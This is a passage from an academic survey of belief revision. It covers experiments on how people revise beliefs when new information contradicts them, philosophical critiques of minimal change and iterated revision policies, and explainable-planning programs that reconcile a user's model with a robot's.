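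A second experiment gave 43 students problems written only in symbols, with five answers to choose from. About a quarter still gave up just the fact. In modus tollens problems, the most popular answer (44%) was to become unsure of both the rule and the fact, an option the first experiment had not offered.

The instructions may have favoured giving up the rule. They described the first statements as well established and free of mistakes, and the new information as equally true. A student who accepts this can hardly deny a plain fact, but she can read "if A, then B" as a rule with exceptions.

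The third experiment used everyday stories with 35 students. In one, a photography club admits non-students if it receives student fees and charges dues. The club meets both conditions, but its by-laws turn out to exclude non-students. In 82% of the answers to problems of this kind, students gave up the if-then rule.

Other problems gave students two linked rules, "if C, then H" and "if H, then M", and the fact C. The students then learned that H was false. Nothing contradicted M, but in 81% of the answers students treated it as uncertain, and it made no difference whether the problem had listed M among the initial beliefs. Doyle's program would also have withdrawn M, because M had lost its only support. Harman's rule allows this too, since the students could see that their reason for M was no good.

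### Testing the distance between worlds

Elio and Pelletier also tested four definitions of minimal change based on possible worlds, including Dalal's. In one problem, the students believed that A and B were both true, then learned that at least one was false. Under Dalal's definition, they should conclude that exactly one is false, as in the case of Smith and Jones.

Of the 120 students from the first experiment, 12% chose that answer. The other 88% believed only what the new information said. When another 43 students had four answers to choose from, 7% followed Dalal's definition and 51% said they were unsure about A and unsure about B. That answer leaves out the information that at least one of the two is false, although some students may have used it as shorthand. Almost no student in the larger group gave answers that matched a single definition on all five problems.

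These students didn't look for the nearest world. Elio and Pelletier suggest that they instead kept whatever they could believe without doubt after considering the old and new information together.

### Doubt and plausibility

The first Alberta experiment gave participants no answer option for doubting the rule without rejecting it. In *Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning*, Politzer and Carles (2001) let 80 business students in Paris deny or doubt either premise, or write their own answer. The premises came from two different informants in a story about space travel, so that the students could question them separately. About 78% of the answers expressed doubt and 17% were denials.

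Two of the four kinds of problem had no "if" in them. One began with "A or B" and the other with "not both A and B", each followed by a single fact. Even in these problems, students revised the compound sentence more often than the fact, by 46% to 30% for "A or B" (not a statistically reliable difference) and by 59% to 21% for "not both A and B". Politzer and Carles conclude that rules are vulnerable because they connect two claims and so can be wrong in more ways. Only 15 to 20% of the students revised both premises, which Politzer and Carles take as some evidence that people do prefer minimal changes.

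Their second experiment varied how believable the rule was. Thirty-six psychology students read pairs of everyday rules with the same consequence, which nineteen other people had already rated for plausibility. In one pair, Alex will replace his car if it is beyond repair, and Bastien will replace his if his neighbour buys a new one. When the conclusion turned out to be false, the students revised the implausible rule 91% of the time but the plausible one only 44% of the time. With a plausible rule, they blamed the fact slightly more often than the rule. The rules all had the same logical form, so the difference must come from their content.

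This result makes it hard to say that people protect either rules or facts as such. *What to Believe When Inferences are Contradicted* (Elio, 1997) found that people treated causal relations, promises and definitions differently, even though all of them can take the form "if A, then B". A ranking by entrenchment can accommodate this, because its formal conditions don't require rules to rank high or low. But the ranking has to reflect what people know about the subject matter, such as cars or neighbours.

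### Disabling conditions

When a plausible rule fails, it is often easy to think of a reason. Psychologists call such a reason a disabling condition, a circumstance that prevents the consequence even though the "if" part is true. For example, a struck match may fail to light because it is wet, but it is harder to think of something that would stop a cut finger from bleeding. The psychologist Denise Cummins found that people's willingness to draw a conclusion from a causal rule depends on how easily such conditions come to mind.

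According to Politzer and Carles, Elio found that people tended to keep a causal rule and give up the fact when the rule had few disabling conditions, and to do the opposite when it had many. The pattern was less clear for modus tollens, and in one study the differences were small.

A disabling condition lets a person keep most of a rule. If she learns that a match was struck and did not light, she can replace "if a match is struck, it lights" with "if a match is struck and it is dry, it lights". Elio and Pelletier call this patching. The patched rule follows from the original, so she adds nothing and loses only the original's predictions about wet matches. Falappa and colleagues weaken retracted rules for the same purpose.

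Who states a condition also matters. Suppose people know that a ruin has a force field if Pings live there, and then hear that it has one if the Pings had to protect their homes. They become less willing to conclude that a ruin has a force field just because Pings live there. Rosemary Stevenson and David Over found that an added requirement like this has a stronger effect when an expert states it than when a novice does.

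None of these experiments measured whether people would accept an unwelcome claim. Elio and Pelletier cite considerable evidence that people are more likely to reject, ignore or reinterpret information that conflicts with their beliefs. They set this tendency aside by requiring the students to accept the new information, which people hearing an argument in everyday life don't have to do.

### Revisions in people's own words

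A list of answers limits how people can respond. Byrne and Walsh, in *Contradictions and Counterfactuals* (2002), asked 28 psychology students in Dublin to draw the conclusion themselves, read the contradiction on the next page, and write down what they now believed. The stories were again about aliens. One group read plain rules, such as "if Pings lived in the ruin, it had a force field", and the other read counterfactual versions, such as "if Pings had lived in the ruin, it would have had a force field".

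| Type of rule and inference | Changed the rule | Changed the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, modus ponens | 33% | 41% |
| Plain, modus tollens | 54% | 18% |
| Counterfactual, modus ponens | 16% | 53% |
| Counterfactual, modus tollens | 38% | 13% |

For plain rules, the students changed the rule in 44% of cases overall and the fact in 30%, a difference that is not statistically reliable. They rarely called the rule false and far more often reinterpreted it, for instance by writing that not all As are Bs. The lists of answers in earlier experiments did not include such revisions.

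What people changed depended mainly on the inference. Byrne and Walsh explain this by the possibilities people hold in mind. Someone who reads "if A, then B" first pictures only the case where both are true, which is enough for modus ponens. If she then learns that B is false, she can still think of the case where neither is true, which fits both the rule and the news, so she gives up A. For modus tollens, she has already eliminated every case except the one where neither is true. When the news rules out that case as well, she concludes that the rule is wrong.

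Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi (2004), in *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency*, also start from the possibilities that people picture, but their theory points the other way. It has three principles:

1. People check whether claims are consistent by trying to picture a single possibility in which all of them hold.
2. If an undeniable fact causes a conflict, they retract any claim that is especially dubious or that contradicts the fact by itself. Otherwise they retract the claim whose pictured possibilities fail to match the fact.
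3. They use their knowledge of causes to explain how the conflict arose.

By the second principle, people should give up the rule when a modus ponens conclusion is contradicted, because not-B conflicts with their picture of A and B together. When a modus tollens conclusion is contradicted, they should give up the fact, because the new information, A, matches that picture. The Dublin students did the opposite. Byrne and Walsh acknowledge that other studies found the predicted pattern, and suspect that the different lists of answers are responsible. Their own study didn't use such lists, but 28 students in two groups are too few to settle the question.

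The third principle has had more influence on later work. It implies that people often ask what happened instead of which sentence to delete. According to *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of this research, a plausible explanation may lead people to overlook an inconsistency whether or not the explanation is true.

### An operator guided by explanations

*Human-Aware Belief Revision* turns this idea into a formal operation. In its example, Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie doesn't have insomnia. He explains that Charlie is worried but has a coping strategy, and that worried people with a coping strategy don't have insomnia. Alice revises her beliefs as follows.

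1. She checks that Bob's premises imply his claim, are consistent, and include nothing unnecessary.
2. She writes out her general rule as one rule for Charlie and another for Diana, and adds Bob's premises to her list.
3. If the combined list is inconsistent, she considers every removal set, minimal or not.
4. She keeps only the removal sets that leave Bob's claim still following from the list.
5. She chooses one of these and removes it.

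The list has one minimal conflict, which consists of her rule about Charlie and Bob's three premises. Bob's claim depends on all three premises, so step 4 requires her to give up the rule about Charlie. She may also give up the rule about Diana, the belief that Diana is worried, or both. The method of Falappa and colleagues would never remove a belief about Diana, because none is part of the conflict.

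The change is the number of simple facts that follow from Alice's list only before or only after the revision, divided by the number that follow before, after, or both. If she removes only the rule about Charlie, the change is 3/6, or 0.5. If she removes both rules, it is 4/6, or about 0.67, because she also stops expecting Diana to have insomnia.

Four postulates characterize the operator. It shares three of them, inclusion, consistency and reversion, with the method of Falappa and colleagues. The fourth, strong acceptance, requires the explained claim to follow from the revised beliefs. None of the four corresponds to relevance or core-retainment, which require a reason for each removal, so Alice could also discard an unrelated belief about her bicycle. The operator is therefore compatible with almost anything people might do once they have accepted an explanation, including making the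 smallest possible change, and it doesn't predict which revision they will choose.

### Three experiments with explanations

In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) report three experiments on people recruited online. Each participant worked through nine everyday problems of three types.

- Type I has one rule and one fact, and the news contradicts what follows from them.
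- Type II has two rules with the same "if" part, and the news contradicts the consequence of one of them.
- Type III is like Type II, except that the news contradicts both consequences. For example, a struck match gives light, a struck match gives off smoke, and Mary struck a match, but it produced neither.

In the first experiment, 62 people explained in their own words why the expected result had not occurred. Vasileiou and colleagues scored an explanation as non-minimal if it implied changing or rejecting a rule, and as minimal if it implied that the fact was wrong.

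In the second experiment, 60 people saw the same problems together with an explanation that the experimenters described as trustworthy. Each explanation was a disabling condition that participants in the first experiment had suggested, for example that a wet match gives neither light nor smoke. The participants then said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. A revision counted as non-minimal if it changed a rule or more than two statements.

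The third experiment, also with 60 people, replaced each general rule with four specific ones. The researchers counted the statements each person discarded or altered and compared the total with the number they considered sufficient.

| Experiment | Task | Answers scored as non-minimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write an explanation | 416 of 499 (83%) |
| 2 | Revise after receiving an explanation | 413 of 483 (86%) |
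| 3 | Revise specific rules after receiving an explanation | 317 of 472 (67%) |

In the third experiment, one change was enough to restore consistency for Types I and II, and at most two for Type III. Participants averaged 2.14 changes for Type I, 2.87 for Type II and 3.81 for Type III. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* reports an earlier version of the second experiment, which used only Types II and III and in which 92% of the answers were classed as non-minimal. Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that people prefer revisions that explain the conflict, even when these change more than consistency requires.

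### What counted as a minimal change

The first two experiments do not establish that conclusion, because they count any change to a rule as non-minimal. Vasileiou and colleagues reason that a general rule carries more information than a single fact, since it also applies to other people and occasions. They acknowledge that dropping the rule and dropping the fact are equally valid under standard base revision. Other measures favour dropping the rule. Suppose worried people find it hard to concentrate, Alice was worried, and she concentrated easily.

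| Measure | Smaller change |
|---|---|
| Number of sentences removed | Neither, since each option removes one |
| Situations the sentence rules out | Giving up the rule, which excludes only those where Alice is worried and concentrates easily, while the fact excludes all those where she isn't worried |
| Dalal's distance | Giving up the rule, which reverses one simple sentence instead of two |
| Predictions about other people | Giving up the fact |

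Byrne and Walsh use the second measure when they write that facts convey more information than rules. By that standard, most answers in the first two experiments were minimal.

Type III is a better test because it has the same structure as the holiday case. Giving up the belief that Mary struck a match is enough, but someone who keeps that belief has to change both rules. In the first two experiments, 81% and 86% of the Type III answers involved changing rules, so most participants did not give up the fewest beliefs possible. But changing both rules is still inclusion-minimal. It is also reasonable if the match was wet, because one cause then explains both failures, whereas Reiter's argument for preferring small repairs assumed that faults occur independently.

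The scoring also counts altering a rule the same as discarding it. A person who adds "unless the match is wet" keeps nearly all of the rule, and may lose less than someone who gives up the fact and concludes that Mary never struck a match.

The tasks encouraged people to change rules. In the first, the question was why the result had not occurred, which prompts people to look for an explanation even if they otherwise would not. In the second, every explanation was an exception to a rule, so participants who trusted it had good reason to change that rule. The neighbour's explanation in the holiday case would instead lead most people to give up the fact and keep the rules about opening hours, because they believe that a holiday is not an ordinary working day. An experiment with both kinds of explanation could show whether people prefer to change rules or follow whichever explanation they receive.

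### When the explanation reaches further than the news

The third experiment provides the strongest evidence against minimal change because it counts changes directly, which avoids the dispute about rules and facts. But its minimum was the number of changes needed to accommodate the news, and accepting the explanation can require more.

In one Type I problem, participants are given four rules and two facts. The rules are that orange juice and cola each give energy to Tom and to Sarah if they contain sugar, and the facts are that both drinks do. Participants then learn that the juice gave Tom no energy, and that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. Changing one belief is enough to accommodate this information. But someone who infers that Tom has such a disorder has no reason to expect the cola to give him energy either, so if she keeps both facts, she has to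 change two rules. The average number of changes for Type I problems was 2.14.

In a Type III problem, Patrick is nervous about a speech and an interview. During the speech, his hands don't shake and he has no butterflies in his stomach. The explanation is that stress-management techniques can prevent both. The techniques should also help in the interview, so a participant who still believes that he was nervous on both occasions has to change four rules. The average for Type III was 3.81.

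This doesn't account for everything, because by the same reasoning most Type II problems should take two changes, and the average was 2.87. Some participants may have extended the explanation further, perhaps deciding that if Alice has ways of coping with worry, she probably sleeps well too. The average also doesn't show which statements each person changed. Still, the match for Types I and III suggests that much of the apparent excess came from participants taking the explanation seriously. Accepting the neighbour's premises affected the agent's beliefs about the commuter bus in the same way.

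People's revisions may therefore be close to minimal if the new information includes everything they have come to believe. An experimenter could test this by giving some participants an explanation that applies to only one case, such as a single wet match, and others an explanation that applies to many, such as a badly made brand of matches. If people change only the rules that the explanation affects, ordinary minimal revision with a larger input describes their revisions well. If they also give up rules about dry matches of other brands, describing their revisions requires a theory that allows broader changes.

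A descriptive theory of how people revise their beliefs has to account for the plausibility of each belief, doubt as well as denial, and the tendency to amend rules. It also has to explain why the order of the information matters, a point on which existing experiments disagree. But people's failure to follow a rule for revising beliefs does not show that the rule is wrong. No matter how many students did it, those who learned that at least one of two claims was false and then called both uncertain lost information they had no reason to doubt.

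The experiments are relevant to a theory of rational revision when people's choices point to a good reason that the theory omits. For example, people sometimes patch a rule instead of giving it up, and their choices also depend on how plausible the rule is. A theory that just counts deleted sentences cannot account for plausibility.

*Human-Aware Belief Revision* presents its operator as a model of how people revise their beliefs, for AI systems that need to track what their users believe, and not as a replacement for other methods. Such a system may need to predict that Alice will stop expecting Diana to have insomnia. Whether she should stop is a separate question that depends on whether Bob has given her any reason to think that Diana has a coping strategy too.

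## 2000 to 2026: is minimal change a good rule?

Researchers usually justify their theories of belief revision by appealing to minimal change. In "Two Dogmas of Belief Revision" (2000), Rott argues that the AGM theory does not rest on that idea. He criticizes two maxims: that an agent who accepts new information should change her old beliefs as little as possible, and that, when she has a choice, she should give up her least entrenched beliefs, meaning those she is least reluctant to lose. Rott finds both maxims in the writings of the theory's founders and in his own, and calls them dogmas because researchers repeated them without following them. He takes no position on whether people ought to be conservative in changing their beliefs.

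### No revision is the smallest

Suppose some news contradicts an agent's belief set. We could compare two ways of accepting it by listing every old belief she loses and every new belief she gains under each. One revision would be a smaller change than the other if its list were a proper part of the other's. Rott proves that if two different revisions both give consistent belief sets that contain the news, each involves a change that the other does not, so neither is the smaller change.

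Let a again stand for the neighbour's premises joined into one sentence, and suppose two listeners with the same old beliefs accept a. One concludes that today is not an ordinary working day (¬d), and the other has no view about it. The second seems to have changed less because she did not acquire the belief a∧¬d, but she gave up a belief that the first kept. Both used to believe a→¬d because they thought a was false, and if the second had kept that belief, she would have had to infer ¬d. The same argument works for any sentence that only one listener ends up believing.

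Taken literally, the first maxim permits every revision, because none is larger than any other. An agent who kept only the beliefs that all these revisions share would believe only the new information and its consequences, as in full meet contraction.

A defender could apply the maxim to contraction, where the agent only loses beliefs and some changes are therefore smaller than others. Rott replies that if the agent loses less at that stage, she gains more when she adds the new information. The agent who kept as many beliefs as possible came to believe that it was raining in Lima for this reason.

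Rott proves that an agent who loses as few true beliefs as possible must end up with an opinion on every question. This is a problem for another possible defence of minimal change, which counts only true beliefs because false ones are not worth keeping. He also proves that correcting a mistake always means losing some true beliefs, unless the agent ends up believing every truth. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the shop is open and has no view on whether it is raining in Lima, where it is in fact raining. She then believes "the shop is open or it is raining in Lima", which is true. When she learns that the shop is closed, she has to give up this belief, or she would infer that it is raining in Lima without any evidence.

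### When the weaker belief should stay

Rott objects to the second maxim with a case structured like this. An agent believes that the museum is closed and, less firmly, that its café is open. She is surest that the café is open whenever the museum is. She also believes "if the café is open, the museum is closed", but only because she thinks the museum is closed. This conditional is as entrenched as her belief about the museum, and so more entrenched than her belief about the café.

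Now she learns that the museum is open. Her belief about the café and the conditional together imply that the museum is closed, so she can't keep both. By the maxim, she should give up the belief about the café. Under the AGM theory, she keeps that belief and drops the conditional, which is plainly right, since an open museum means an open café.

The maxim does better if she considers every conflict. The conditional also conflicts with her rule that the café opens whenever the museum does, and in that conflict the conditional is the weaker belief. A method that gives up the weakest belief in each conflict would remove both the conditional and the belief about the café, but she would immediately infer the belief about the café again from the rule and the news. Rott's example therefore refutes the usual version of the advice, which addresses a single conflict. He leaves open whether someone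 could find a version that covers all conflicts together.

### Conservatism as one value among several

Grove's theorem suggests another defence of minimal change. Every revision that satisfies all the AGM postulates selects the nearest worlds in some ranking, so it seems to minimize something. Rott answers that "nearest" is only an interpretation, because one could reverse the ranking and call the same worlds the farthest. The postulates also allow an agent to drop all her old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them. And when several worlds tie for nearest, she keeps only what is true in all of them, which puts treating the tied worlds equally ahead of keeping as many beliefs as she can.

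A more modest defence makes conservatism one value among several. Quine wanted beliefs to fit experience, be simple and change little, and he later added modesty, generality, refutability and precision. Rott observes that conservatism is the only item on this list that compares new beliefs with old ones. One could therefore judge the possible revisions by the other criteria first and use conservatism to break ties. That would avoid Rott's objections, but conservatism would have little influence whenever the evidence or the explanations favour one revision.

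Lin considers a similar weakening, in which an agent should keep beliefs that the news does not contradict, other things being equal. Anyone who adopts it still has to explain when other things are equal, and Lin's examples show why. Suppose an agent believes that her bicycle is green, hears something irrelevant about the weather, and for no reason concludes that the bicycle is blue. She later remembers this lapse while learning when the shop opens. The news about the shop is compatible with all her beliefs, so under the unqualified rule she should keep believing that the bicycle is blue.

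Lin's case of the composers challenges the rule even for someone who has made no mistakes. An agent believes that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. When she learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, she stops believing that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet was French, but still believes that Satie was French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots too. This doesn't contradict anything she now believes, so by the AGM postulates she should keep her belief about Satie and conclude that all three were French. Lin thinks she may reasonably consider it possible that all three were Italian, and so drop her belief about Satie even though nothing contradicts it.

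A defender can reply that "all French" requires one of the original beliefs of Lin's agent to be wrong, while "all Italian" requires two. That is a good reason to prefer "all French" if the agent's errors are independent and equally likely, as in Reiter's argument for small repairs. Without that assumption, Lin's agent seems no less rational than one who follows the postulates.

### Choosing among outcomes

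In the July 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Hansson still describes the AGM model and its descendants as the core of the subject. He also presents descriptor revision, an alternative he set out in a 2017 book.

In descriptor revision the agent chooses directly among the belief sets she could end up with, instead of selecting remainders of her old beliefs. The input is a condition on the outcome, called a descriptor. It uses a symbol 𝔅 for "the agent believes that":

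- 𝔅x requires her to believe x, as in revision.
- ¬𝔅x requires her not to believe x, as in contraction.
- 𝔅x∨𝔅¬x requires her to make up her mind about x.

One operation handles all of these. The agent chooses an available belief set that meets the condition, presumably the most choiceworthy one or the one closest to her current beliefs. If none meets it, her beliefs stay as they are.

In the holiday case, the available outcomes might include one where today is not a working day, one where the opening hours have changed, and one where she has no view on the matter. All of them would include her belief about her bicycle, because nobody has given her a reason to consider an outcome without it. If no available outcome contains the neighbour's premises, she rejects them, so the theory doesn't need a separate test of whether premises are credible.

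The recovery postulate does not hold here. When the reader of the Cleopatra novel stops believing that she had a child, he can go straight to having no opinion about her children.

Hansson argues that choosing among outcomes is more plausible than choosing among remainders or possible worlds, because in an infinite language these are infinite and no mind could survey them. This is an advantage if the agent has only a few outcomes to consider, but someone must still decide which outcomes are available and how close each one is. Levi had also asked agents to compare whole belief states, judging each by the value of its information. Descriptor revision is more general because it doesn't specify a standard, so it also provides no basis for preferring one outcome to another.

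### Why each revision needs a new ranking

After an agent accepts the neighbour's argument, her ranking of possible worlds is still centred on her old beliefs, so it can guide only one revision. Lin explains that the agent has to use the news to revise the ranking as well, and then believe whatever is true in all the worlds that now rank best.

Darwiche and Pearl proposed four conditions for this in 1997. In the table, x is the first piece of news and y the next.

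| Condition | In symbols | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If y implies x, then (K*x)*y = K*y | Worlds where x is true keep their order among themselves. |
| DP2 | If y implies ¬x, then (K*x)*y = K*y | Worlds where x is false keep their order among themselves. |
| DP3 | If x ∈ K*y, then x ∈ (K*x)*y | A world where x is true stays ahead of any world where x is false that it was ahead of. |
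| DP4 | If ¬x ∉ K*y, then ¬x ∉ (K*x)*y | A world where x is true does not fall behind any world where x is false that it was level with. |

DP2 solves a problem in the holiday case. The neighbour's admission that today is not a holiday implies that the conjunction of his premises was false. By DP2, the agent should then believe what she would have believed if she had heard only the correction, so she again believes that today is an ordinary working day and that the shop is open. Her list of sentences had no record of these beliefs, but the order of the worlds preserves them.

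The same condition, DP2, gives the wrong result in the party example. Someone who heard in one sentence that Alice and Bob were at the party has to give up both claims, even though only Alice stayed at home. A correction can discredit all or part of a message, but DP2 always treats it as discrediting the whole message.

The four conditions allow many policies. The radical policy moves every world where the news is true ahead of every world where it is false. The conservative policy, which Craig Boutilier developed in the 1990s, moves only the best worlds where the news is true to the front and keeps the rest in their existing order. It changes the ranking as little as it can while still accepting the news, so it extends minimal change from beliefs to the ranking behind them.

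Rott, who worked out an equivalent policy for entrenchment, concludes that it has unacceptable results. In an example he takes from Darwiche and Pearl, an agent with no beliefs about Fred learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird. When she learns that Fred is red, she moves only the worlds where Fred is a red bird to the front. Among the worlds where Fred is not a bird, those where he is red remain level with those where he is not. When she gives up the belief that Fred is a bird, she therefore also stops believing that he is red, although nobody has questioned it. Jin and Thielscher's stricter condition, which Lin reports, avoids this. It requires a world where the news is true to move ahead of any world where the news is false that was level with it.

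The policy can also hold on to old beliefs for too long. Suppose the agent believes that Barney is French or Flemish, learns that he is not French, and then learns that he is not Flemish. Under the conservative policy, she concludes that he is French, because she holds her original belief more firmly than the first piece of news. Under the radical policy, she would conclude that he is neither. The conservative agent accepts whatever she has just heard, however surprising, but gives it up first at the next conflict. Rott does not find this a coherent attitude to recent information.

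### A policy that can miss the truth forever

One can also judge a policy by whether it leads to true beliefs. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent who starts with a ranked set of possible worlds and receives an endless stream of observations. Every observation is true, and every true observation eventually appears. The agent learns the truth if her beliefs eventually settle permanently on the actual world, even if she can't tell that they have.

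Their example of failure has three worlds and two kinds of observation. Suppose an agent wants to know which buses serve a stop, and the possibilities are only the 1, only the 2, or both. She can see a 1 or a 2 arrive, but she can't learn from any single observation that one of them never comes.

To settle on "only the 1" under the conservative policy, she must rank it ahead of "both" at the start. Otherwise "both" would remain among the best worlds no matter how many 1s she saw. Likewise, she must rank "only the 2" ahead of "both" to be able to settle on it. The table shows what she believes with this ranking if both buses serve the stop.

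| Bus observed | Conservative policy | Radical policy | Eliminating refuted worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only the 1 | only the 1 | only the 1 |
| 2 | only the 2 | both | both |
| 1 | only the 1 | both | both |
| 2 | only the 2 | both | both |

When the first 2 arrives, the conservative agent moves "only the 2" to the front, because it is the best-ranked world that contains a 2. Her ranking no longer reflects that she has already seen a 1. She changes her mind whenever a bus differs from the one before, and she never reaches "both". No other starting ranking would help, because any ranking that lets her discover "both" prevents her from discovering one of the other two. Eliminating every world that an observation refutes works in all three cases, provided that "both" starts last.

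Whether the conservative policy fails depends on the kind of problem. Baccini and colleagues prove that it succeeds whenever each world has a finite set of observations that are true together only in that world. The agent can start by ranking all worlds as equally plausible. The actual world stays among the most plausible because every observation is true in it, and each rival drops below it as soon as an observation refutes that rival. The bus problem lacks this property, because everything you can observe at a stop served only by the 1 bus you can also observe at a stop served by both buses.

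If the agent could also observe denials, for example by reading on a notice that the 2 does not stop here, the conservative policy would succeed. It succeeds in every problem that has finitely many worlds and lets the agent observe the denial of anything she can observe. It can still fail when there are infinitely many worlds.

The starting ranking also matters. With finitely many worlds, the conservative policy finds the truth exactly when the ranking meets two requirements. First, each world must be among the best-ranked worlds for some observation that is true in it. Second, for every rival ranked equally with that world, at least one such observation must be false in the rival. In the bus problem, "both" fails the first requirement because every observation true in it is also true in a better-ranked world.

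### When some of the data are wrong

These positive results assume that every observation is true. Baccini and colleagues also allow a finite number of errors, each of which a later observation corrects. Suppose the shop is open and the post office closed, and the agent starts with all four combinations level. She hears the following reports:

1. The post office is open (false).
2. The shop is closed (false).
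3. The shop is open.
4. The post office is closed, which she then hears again and again.

Under the conservative policy, the first three reports change the ranking only of the worlds in which the post office is open. The two worlds in which it is closed stay as plausible as each other, so when the fourth report makes them the most plausible of all, she has no view about the shop. She never forms one, although she has heard the truth about the shop and nobody has contradicted it since.

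Eliminating refuted worlds does worse, because the first error removes the actual world for good. The radical policy succeeds here, and Baccini and colleagues note that corrected errors do not affect the beliefs it finally reaches. This is a strong argument for the policy when errors are rare and someone always corrects them. A person listening to neighbours has no guarantee of either, and under the radical policy she always believes the latest speaker.

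The AGM rule for new information that is consistent with current beliefs can also limit learning. Lin compares strategies for finding out whether all ravens are black. A sceptic who believes only what follows from her observations never concludes that they are, however many black ravens she sees. An agent who adopts the generalization after seeing 100 black ravens, and drops it if a non-black one appears, eventually gets the right answer whether or not all ravens are black.

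Yet her hundredth step breaks the AGM postulate of inclusion, because the generalization doesn't follow from her old beliefs and the latest raven. To satisfy the postulate, she would have to believe from the start either that all ravens are black or that all ravens are black if the first hundred are. The second belief would lead her to the same conclusions about ravens, so AGM agents can learn the generalization, but only if they start with suitable beliefs.

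### Beliefs as high probabilities

The theories above treat belief as all or nothing. Many philosophers instead say that an agent believes a claim when the probability she gives it reaches some threshold above one half, such as 0.9. If she gives each of three premises a probability of 0.95, the probability of their conjunction may be as low as 0.85. She can therefore believe every premise of an argument without believing its conclusion.

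*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) defines a minimal revision for such beliefs. If the probability of the news already reaches the threshold, nothing changes. Otherwise the agent raises it exactly to the threshold, whereas ordinary conditioning would raise it to 1. She multiplies the probabilities of all the worlds where the news is true by one factor, and those of all the other worlds by another. Worlds within each group so keep their relative probabilities, much as DP1 and DP2 preserve the order of worlds within each group.

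Of all the assignments that give the news this probability, theirs differs least from the old probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability assignments. Other assignments have the same total change in the probabilities of individual worlds, so that total would not single theirs out.

Minimal revision in this sense conflicts with logical closure. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the agent thinks it 97% likely that her bicycle is green, whether or not the neighbour is right. After she accepts a, its probability is 0.9 and the probability that her bicycle is green is still 0.97, so she believes both. But their conjunction has a probability of about 0.87, so she doesn't believe the conjunction.

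Flaminio and colleagues determine exactly when the revised beliefs are logically closed. If the agent did not already believe the news, closure holds only when she believes nothing except the news and its consequences, so she cannot also keep unrelated beliefs. This is because the news has exactly the threshold probability after the revision. If she also believes y, closure requires the conjunction of the news and y to reach the threshold too, which leaves no probability for worlds where the news is true and y is false. The method gives every world some probability, so there are no such worlds, and y follows from the news.

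Threshold revision can also violate the AGM postulate that accepting something compatible with your beliefs removes none of them, sometimes for good reason. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that today is or isn't a holiday. She gives the commuter bus an 82% chance of running on a holiday and 98% otherwise, which makes 90% overall, so she believes it is running. When she accepts that today is a holiday, the chance falls to about 84%, and she gives up the belief. The holiday doesn't contradict her belief, since buses often run on holidays, but it makes the belief less well supported. A theory that removes beliefs only to avoid contradiction would have her keep it.

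Hansson's encyclopedia article cites evidence that people do not fully believe something and assign it a degree of uncertainty at the same time, which counts against defining belief by a threshold. In 2023 he proposed giving each full belief a probability of 1 or infinitely close to 1. The conjunction of two such beliefs then also has a probability of 1 or infinitely close to 1, so full beliefs are logically closed. When the new information is consistent, the changes in full belief are exactly the AGM revisions. The agent has to give infinitely small probabilities to the worlds she has ruled out, and the relative sizes of these probabilities replace a ranking.

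## 2017 to 2026: software that repairs a listener's beliefs or its own

Someone who explains a decision often has to guess which of the listener's beliefs stand in the way of accepting it. Since 2017, researchers have written programs that calculate what a listener would have to add to her beliefs, and sometimes what she would have to give up, before the program's conclusion follows from them. The methods come from belief revision and fault diagnosis, but the programs mostly minimize how much they have to tell the listener rather than how many beliefs she gives up.

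### Explaining a plan by changing the listener's model

A planning program starts from a model, which describes a situation, a goal and the available actions, including what each action requires and what it changes. The program looks for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A person with a different model may find the resulting plan wasteful or impossible. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed model reconciliation, in which the program changes the person's model until the plan is the most efficient there too.

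Their example is a robot called Fetch, which may topple if it drives with its arm out or its torso raised. To carry a block across a room it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who expects it simply to pick up the block and drive has a model that differs from the robot's in three ways:

- Driving requires a tucked arm.
- Driving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

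Telling her the first is enough, because the robot's plan is then optimal in her model too. Her model is still wrong in two places, and learning about one of them can undo the explanation. If she later learns that driving requires a lowered torso, she will think the robot needs a separate crouching step and that its plan cannot work. If the explanation had also mentioned that tucking lowers the torso, nothing else she learned about the robot's model would have undone it. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic. It is longer than the shortest explanation but shorter than a list of every difference between the two models.

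To find the shortest explanation, the program starts from the user's model and changes one item at a time to match its own. Every change counts equally, though the same search works if some count more than others. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several shortest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

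### Adding sentences and retracting what conflicts

Stylianos Vasileiou, whose group later ran the 2025 experiments on how people revise their beliefs, restated the problem in logic. The program has a knowledge base A, the user has a knowledge base H, and a conclusion follows from A but not from H. An explanation is a set E of sentences from A such that the conclusion follows from (H ∪ E) \ R, where R is the set of old beliefs the user has to retract for consistency. R may not include anything in E.

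The first version assumed that the user's knowledge base was part of the program's, so nothing ever had to be retracted. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, dropped that assumption. They remark that R, the set of retracted beliefs, should intuitively be as small as possible, but they do not require it. A later version for dialogues adds the premises and requires R to be inclusion-minimal. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) includes both E and R in the explanation, so the user learns what to add and what to drop.

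Suppose a program that schedules errands has left the shop off today's list. Its knowledge base contains two separate reasons why the shop is closed. One is that today is a holiday and the shop closes on holidays. The other is that a cable broke, a broken cable cuts off the power, and the shop closes when the power is out. The user believes that today is a working day, that the shop opens on working days, that the commuter bus is running, and that the bus does not run on holidays.

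| | Holiday | Broken cable |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the explanation | 2 | 3 |
| Simple sentences or denials in it, counting repeats | 3 | 5 |
| Fewest old beliefs the user must give up | 2 | 1 |

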